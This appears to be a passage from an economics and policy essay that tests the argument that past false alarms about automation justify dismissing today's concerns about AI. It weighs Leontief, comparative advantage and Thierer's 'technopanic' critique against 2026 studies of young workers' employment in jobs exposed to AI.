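The rule assumes that every alarm has the same unknown chance *q* of being real, and that all values of *q* between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start. After five false alarms, each value of *q* has a weight proportional to (1 − *q*)⁵, and the weighted average of *q* is one in seven.

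One could arrive at five by counting the machine-breaking of the Industrial Revolution and the scares of the 1920s, 1960s, 1980s and 1990s. The last of these included Jeremy Rifkin's book *The End of Work* (1995). As Mokyr and colleagues recall, Rifkin approvingly cited a union leader's prediction that within 30 years as little as 2 per cent of the world's workforce would be enough to produce all the goods it needed. Other ways of counting give other answers:

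| What counts as a past case | Real alarms | Chance that the next is real |
|---|---|---|
| 50 separate press scares | 0 | 1 in 52 (2%) |
| Five waves of alarm | 0 | 1 in 7 (14%) |
| Five waves, with the hand spinners' alarm counted as real | 1 | 2 in 7 (29%) |
| The Industrial Revolution alone | 0 | 1 in 3 (33%) |
| The Industrial Revolution alone, with the hand spinners' alarm counted as real | 1 | 2 in 3 (67%) |

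Schneider and Vipond argued in 2023 that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for the changes now under way, because of its scale, so the bottom rows are less contrived than they may look. Even the Luddites may not belong in the record. Mokyr and colleagues write that those in Nottingham cared more about low wages and working practices than about machines as such, and that the clearest attempt to slow mechanisation came from the wool croppers of Yorkshire.

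None of these numbers is a forecast. The rule gives a chance of one in two when there is no evidence, which favors the alarmists, and it treats alarms as independent when many of them echoed one another. But the example shows that fears can be "usually overblown" and still leave a risk large enough to prepare for, as most people would for a one-in-seven chance of losing their house.

### Leontief's horses

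The best argument for treating new machines as different from earlier ones is that they can do mental work. Furman (2017), in *Should We Be Reassured If Automation in the Future Looks Like Automation in the Past?*, describes a dispute between optimists who think AI is no different from earlier technologies and others who think it is different because it replaces cognitive tasks. Wassily Leontief made the second argument in 1982, writing that past experience was no longer a reliable guide because machines were taking over the functions of the human nervous system as well as those of muscle (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

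Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, compared workers to the farm horses that tractors replaced. In the chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprinted, Leontief argued that steam power replaced human muscle, but people still had to control the new machines, so demand for mental work grew and wages rose. Computers, in his account, take over the mental work too, so a displaced worker may then have no other industry to move to, just as the horses had none. Accepting lower pay only delays replacement, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the tractor, because machines keep improving while wages can fall only so far before people can't live on them.

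Leontief made an exception for creative imagination, which he thought machines could not replace. He also noted that people, unlike horses, can vote, and he expected them to choose shorter working hours and incomes topped up from outside the labour market.

Mokyr and colleagues accept much of this. They write that early machines could not reason, read, compute or make snap decisions. If AI and robotics continue on their present path, they find it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different" for large sections of the labour market. They still expect most people to have useful work.

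People have said "this time is different" before. Acemoglu and Restrepo quote Leontief's doubt that new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job, and observe that such predictions have not come true. That counts heavily against his timing, but less against his reasoning about what happens once machines can do most mental work. The computers of the following decades could not do that, so his comparison of workers with horses has not had a proper test.

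### What comparative advantage guarantees

Optimists also expect new wants to keep appearing, as they have for two centuries, and people to have a comparative advantage in supplying some of them. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less other output to do it than a machine would. Mokyr and colleagues call the idea that robots could have a comparative advantage in everything nonsensical, and they are right, because the term is relative.

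Suppose that in an hour a robot can write 20 reports or make 10 deliveries, while a person can write one report or make two deliveries. The robot is better at both. But in the time each needs for one delivery, the robot could write two reports and the person only half of one, so as long as robots are scarce, it makes sense for the person to deliver.

This guarantees her useful work, but not a particular wage. If a robot rents for $50 an hour and makes ten deliveries in that time, each delivery costs $5, so nobody will pay her more than $10 an hour to make two. If the rent falls to $5, she can earn at most $1 an hour. Deliveries and reports would be cheaper too, so she might still live well if the price of everything she needed fell as much as her pay. But housing and food depend on land, so their prices might not fall that far. A legal minimum wage above $1 an hour would leave her unemployed.

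The horses probably kept a comparative advantage in something too, but their work no longer covered the cost of feeding them. The outcome then depends on how scarce and expensive the machines remain, which the principle of comparative advantage does not predict. Mokyr and colleagues seem to recognise the problem, since they think some workers' wages may need to be supplemented through redistribution.

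### Motives, reforms and failed forecasts

Thierer's account of why people are pessimistic, like his fear cycle, does not show that they are mistaken, because a fear that arises for bad reasons can still be correct.

Thierer does have a good reply, which is that motives affect how far anyone should trust a warning. Probability theory makes this exact:

odds of danger after an alarm = odds before it × (chance of an alarm if the danger is real ÷ chance of an alarm if it is not)

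If newspapers would print the same alarm nine times out of ten whether or not the danger was real, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the alarm should not change anyone's estimate of the odds. If journalists and campaigners would have raised the alarm anyway, that is a reason to ignore them and look at other evidence, but not a reason to think the danger is small.

Some warnings also led people to reduce the harm. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau, which noted that telephone companies had asked local businesses to help find work for displaced operators because there were enough of them to be of public interest. Of 78 women surveyed a year after losing their jobs, 51 were working again, although many had spent time unemployed and earned less afterwards. Fear of automation in the early 1960s also helped bring about the Manpower Development and Training Act of 1962,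 under which the American government paid to retrain workers. That programme was probably too small to explain why mass unemployment didn't occur, so it doesn't vindicate the predictions of the time, but it does suggest that even exaggerated alarm can be of some use.

Optimists have motives too, since banks and consultancies that forecast enormous growth often have clients who hope to profit from it. The 2017 Mercatus paper repeats a projection by analysts at Bank of America and Merrill Lynch that robots and AI would perform 45 per cent of manufacturing tasks by 2025, up from 10 per cent. Nobody counts factory tasks precisely, but there is little sign that manufacturers came close. The paper also gives a forecast that one market for AI would grow from $633.8 million in 2014 to more than $6.6 trillion in 2021. That would be a ten-thousandfold increase, so the second figure is probably a slip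 for $6.6 billion.

Hopeful forecasts about work have failed too. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes imagined that his generation's grandchildren might work 15 hours a week. Mokyr and colleagues point out that this forecast had some basis, because the working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and the same trend would have brought it to about 25 by 2015.

Like the alarmists, many of these optimists expected machines to take over human work much sooner than they did. These failed forecasts are poor evidence for either side about what happens to workers when machines do take over their work.

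## How the argument is used against concerns about AI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The letter also asked whether people should automate away all the jobs and whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans. Thierer replied in the Technology Liberation Front's *On “Pausing” AI* (2023) that an AI technopanic seemed to be growing faster than any he had covered in 31 years of work on technology policy. He had once used the same word, “technopanic”, for the scare over MySpace.

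### The pause letter and the 2024 primer

Thierer's fuller reply, the R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, does not use the word "technopanic". The paper, which he wrote with Brent Orrell of the American Enterprise Institute and Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, argues mainly that a pause would do too much harm. Patients might wait longer for software that detects strokes and cancers early. Civil rights law, consumer protection rules and product recalls already apply to AI systems. Rivals might also ignore a pause, as the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons. These are reasons to reject a pause even if the danger is real, and they don't depend on any earlier alarm having been false.

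The 2024 primer relies much more on the label "technopanic". Weiss-Blatt and colleagues apply it to the fear that AI could wipe out humanity. The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, had ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence statement in May 2023. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues write that the label does not mean AI is harmless, and that many critics make level-headed arguments. They list signs of panicked writing: religious language about godlike machines, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping regulation or even military action, and no mention of what such measures would cost.

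Ignoring costs is a real fault in an argument, and the religious language is at least a reason for suspicion. But someone with excellent evidence of an enormous danger would also call for sweeping regulation, so that call should not be treated as a symptom of panic or as evidence that the danger isn't real.

The primer blames the alarm on two incentives. In "AI Panic Marketing", a company advertises the power of its product by warning about it. In "Panic-as-a-Business", organisations that exist to prevent a catastrophe promote fear of it, with help from donors such as Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had spent nearly half a billion dollars in this area. Newspapers also gain readers from alarming coverage. An editor at The Guardian reported that an article on the worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best-case scenarios.

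Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also cite interviews with early signatories of the pause letter. Most did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described, and many were worried about present-day problems. This is a good reason not to count the thousands of signatures as votes for the extinction scenario, and also a reason not to call the signatories panicked.

The primer weakens the historical argument by calling the reaction against AI unprecedented. Critics of Facebook, for example, never accused Mark Zuckerberg of wiping out humanity. If the reaction is unprecedented, there are no similar cases from which to conclude that it will pass.

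### From lost jobs to catastrophe

Reason (2023) explicitly argued from past failed predictions that people should take fears of AI "with a grain of salt". Its examples included a Smithsonian official's forecast that 75 per cent of animal species would die out before 2000.

Failed alarms about employment are particularly weak evidence about catastrophe, because they failed for reasons specific to labour markets, such as the new demand that cheaper goods create. No comparable mechanism makes a released pathogen less infectious, or returns a system to human control once people have lost it. Trial and error, the method Thierer prefers, also works only if people survive their mistakes. The historical record can't include a correct warning of human extinction, because no one would be left to study it.

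The size of the harm matters as well. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a harm costing *L*, which will otherwise occur with probability *p*. The precaution is worth its cost if

*p* > *C* / *L*

After 50 false alarms, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next alarm is real at about 2 per cent. If the harm would be ten times as great as the burden of the precaution, the precaution is worth taking only when that chance is above 10 per cent, so the record is a reason not to act. If the harm would be a thousand times as great, the threshold is 0.1 per cent, and it would take about a thousand false alarms to bring the chance below it.

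Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors could answer that past false alarms are evidence about how reliable the people raising alarms are, whatever the danger. If the same newspapers and foundations exaggerated the dangers to jobs and children, readers should discount their warnings about extinction too. This argument works well against a headline but less well against Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who signed the extinction statement, because anyone can examine their reasons directly.

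A better answer is that, with a large enough *L*, this arithmetic would justify almost any precaution at almost any probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment, wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike and accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. *C* has to include the disasters that precautions can themselves cause.

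That reply seems right to me as accounting, but it requires estimates of *p*, *L* and *C*, and calling a concern a "technopanic" does not provide them.

Thierer accepted in 2013 that prohibition may be right for uranium, so even his own scheme requires someone to judge whether advanced AI is more like uranium or a hammer.

### "The jobs apocalypse that wasn't"

In July 2026 Thierer returned to the subject of employment with the R Street Institute's *AI and the jobs apocalypse that wasn’t*, an article he first published on the British site CapX. It opens with four alarming headlines that could be current but date from 2015 and 2016. The Telegraph warned that robots might shatter the global economic order within a decade, and they did not. Only that headline has a deadline. The others, such as The Atlantic's "A World Without Work", give no date by which they could be proved wrong.

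The forecasts with deadlines that Thierer cites are better evidence. In 2015 the research firm Gartner predicted that automation would eliminate a third of all jobs within ten years. According to Thierer, Hinton said in 2016 that medicine should stop training radiologists because AI would take over the field within five years. American radiologists are still in great demand and earn more than $500,000 on average, so a student who avoided radiology on that advice missed a well-paid career in it.

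The R Street Institute article also describes a 2016 bet between Ethan Mollick, an AI expert, and the economist Rob Seamans. Mollick bet that robots would take half the jobs in warehousing and storage within ten years. According to Thierer, Mollick expected employment to fall to 450,000, and it is now about 1.8 million. Those figures imply a starting point of about 900,000, so employment roughly doubled and Mollick was plainly wrong about warehouses. But shoppers moved online during those years, which shifted work from shops to warehouses, so total employment doesn't measure how many people robots replaced per parcel.

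Thierer explains such failures with two paradoxes. The Jevons paradox is that using a resource more efficiently often increases its total consumption, because lower costs stimulate demand. If AI makes scans cheaper to read, hospitals may order so many more that they need as many radiologists as before. This happens only if demand is elastic enough, as with the mill's cloth, and if each scan still needs a person.

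Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy are often the hardest to automate, while complex calculation is easy for machines. It fits lorry drivers and warehouse staff, but it fits radiologists less well because reading scans takes years to learn. It also describes what machines could do at a particular time, and their abilities change. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper that Thierer cites in his support, has several pages on how far robots have since narrowed the gap in perception and handling.

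All the forecasts Thierer cites failed, but his article is about failed forecasts, so they don't show how often such forecasts fail. To find out, somebody would have to collect forecasts, including optimistic ones, before knowing the results, and then count the failures. Such a count would also remedy Thierer's complaint that consultancies and academics get a "free pass" when they are wrong.

It would include some successes. Frey and Osborne put telemarketers and switchboard operators among the jobs most at risk, and Broady and her co-authors report that employment in them fell by 51 and 47 per cent between 2019 and 2024. Thierer writes that most of the professions Frey and Osborne expected to lose the most jobs grew instead. The working paper he cites does not bear this out:

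| Frey and Osborne's risk group | Occupations | Number that shrank | Average change in employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 21 | −3% |
| Moderate | 18 | 11 | −6% |
| Low | 16 | 8 | +8% |

These are simple averages, in which a tiny occupation counts as much as a large one. Without models, up 131 per cent, the high-risk group's average would be about −6 per cent. The 70 occupations are also not a representative sample of Frey and Osborne's 702, because the researchers took them from lists of the jobs to which AI applied most and least. The table is therefore a poor test of the 2013 study, but it does not support Thierer either.

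### What other 2026 studies found

The result Thierer does quote is more directly about AI. Broady and her co-authors used scores that rate how well Microsoft's Copilot can help with each occupation's work, based on 200,000 conversations with it. Between 2019 and 2024, employment grew by 4 per cent in 38 occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1 per cent in 35 with the lowest. They conclude that an occupation's exposure to AI does not automatically lead to job losses, at least in the short run. Their data end two years after ChatGPT's release, and employment in the high-scoring group dipped slightly in the final year.

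Thierer also cites a report by the investment firm Vanguard, which found that the occupations most exposed to AI automation, about 100 in all, were ahead of the rest of the labour market in both job growth and real wages. These results go against the idea that AI was already destroying exposed occupations, but they don't show which workers within those occupations were getting the jobs.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied that question in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, using payroll records from ADP, which serves American employers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age in the top two fifths with those in the bottom three. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the others. Young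 workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group.

The gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, much as young men stopped entering bootmaking in Victorian England. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. The pattern held when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work.

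Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call these patterns descriptive and say they cannot establish how much of the change AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and national surveys show smaller gaps. They also agree with Thierer's main point, as their first finding is that there is no economy-wide displacement.

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of the word "exposed". *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of AI exposure. Some measures record what workers do with AI, while others estimate what it could do. The measures differ most on the jobs that commentators usually call endangered, such as telemarketing, tax preparation and writing.

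### Disagreement at Mercatus

The day before Thierer's article appeared at R Street, Liya Palagashvili, who directs labour policy at Mercatus, testified to a Senate subcommittee. She shares much of Thierer's view of the evidence in *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026), citing a survey in which about 95 per cent of firms using AI reported no change in total employment. But she treats weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI as warranting attention, and she does not call anyone's concern a panic.

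She doubts that AI is the main cause, because job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in spring 2022, before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors published a partial answer two weeks later. By November 2022, young workers in these occupations had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and they fell below it afterwards.

Payroll records do not include people who work for themselves, and Palagashvili's own research suggests that their number may be growing. From early 2024 to early 2026, applications to start businesses with no apparent plans to hire rose by 26.8 per cent in sectors exposed to AI, such as finance and professional services, and fell by 0.4 per cent in construction and wholesale trade. AI may make it cheaper to work alone, because it can do research and drafting that once required colleagues.

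She presents this as a correlation and says that existing surveys cannot distinguish people who chose self-employment from those who could not find a job. Her testimony also gives no ages for the new solo workers. If most are experienced consultants, they do not account for the missing 23-year-olds.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement saying that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). In the full text, reproduced in Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, they mention "large-scale job displacement" as a possible risk and ask policymakers to build institutions to "steer AI" in a direction that complements people.

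Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok both signed, as Henderson noted with disappointment in *This is something*. Cowen is the Mercatus Center's chairman and faculty director, according to its *Tyler Cowen* page, and Tabarrok holds an endowed chair in economics there, according to its *Alex Tabarrok* page. They signed as individuals, so this was not a change of position by the center.

Cowen had said in May that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but would change most jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports that Cowen expected lawyers and consultants to lose status, and AI to raise American growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year. His view on jobs is consistent with the statement's wording, because displacement can be large without mass unemployment. An extra half point of growth is harder to reconcile with a transformation larger than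 the Industrial Revolution, although the statement says only that this *could* happen. The free-market economist Kling (2026), in *Economics Links, 7/19/2026*, suspected that Cowen was just expressing a mood about AI.

The libertarian Foundation for Economic Education published a direct reply, *We Need to Do Nothing About AI* (Basharzad, 2026). Basharzad argues that the statement makes extraordinary claims on thin evidence, and that governments should do nothing until there is clear evidence of widespread harm. He blames weak youth employment on bad policy, citing Britain's payroll taxes and minimum wage. That may be right about Britain, but it does not explain the American gap, because a general rise in the cost of hiring would affect young people in exposed and unexposed jobs alike.

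To show that such pessimism is old, Basharzad also cites David Ricardo, who warned during the Industrial Revolution that machinery could be "very injurious" to workers. Ricardo's warning is an odd example of a false alarm, because power looms were displacing hand-loom weavers at the time.

### Whether to prepare

Thierer concludes from the failed forecasts that lawmakers should remove barriers to new work rather than plan for the worst case. He writes that pundits and politicians each have a "Big Plan" for labour-market problems that will probably never arise, and that such plans will be costly and poorly targeted. He quotes the economist Stephen Lewarne's warning that "preparing for the wrong labour-market shock" can leave a country less able to adapt.

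His point that nobody knows what the future holds is a good one, but it also means optimists can't know that the problems won't arise. A plan also doesn't have to assume mass unemployment, and some plans depend on forecasts much more than others.

Collecting data hardly depends on one. Palagashvili notes that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 per cent. When the Census Bureau broadened the wording of its question that November, the reported share rose from 10 to 17 per cent. She wants Congress to link surveys of AI use to records of hiring and earnings. Even Basharzad's policy of waiting for clear evidence needs something like this, because otherwise the harm could go undetected.

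Thierer's objection is strongest against retraining, because a government that pays for courses has to guess which skills employers will want. Even so, in 2017 he and his co-authors were willing to consider "automation adjustment assistance". Palagashvili would avoid some of the guessing by letting employers choose the courses and making the tax treatment of training more like that of equipment. Businesses can deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but the tax break for training stops at $5,250 per employee and often excludes training for a new role. But her proposal would also subsidise training that firms would have paid for anyway.

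Income support requires the least foresight because unemployment insurance pays out only when people lose their jobs. It can weaken the incentive to take new work, a drawback lawmakers have to weigh whether or not AI caused the job losses. It would also miss many of the people in the Stanford data, because American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of earnings, and graduates who have never been hired do not have one. Palagashvili suggests benefits that follow workers between jobs and clients, for which ten states have passed voluntary schemes. These would help the newly self-employed but not people with no work at all.
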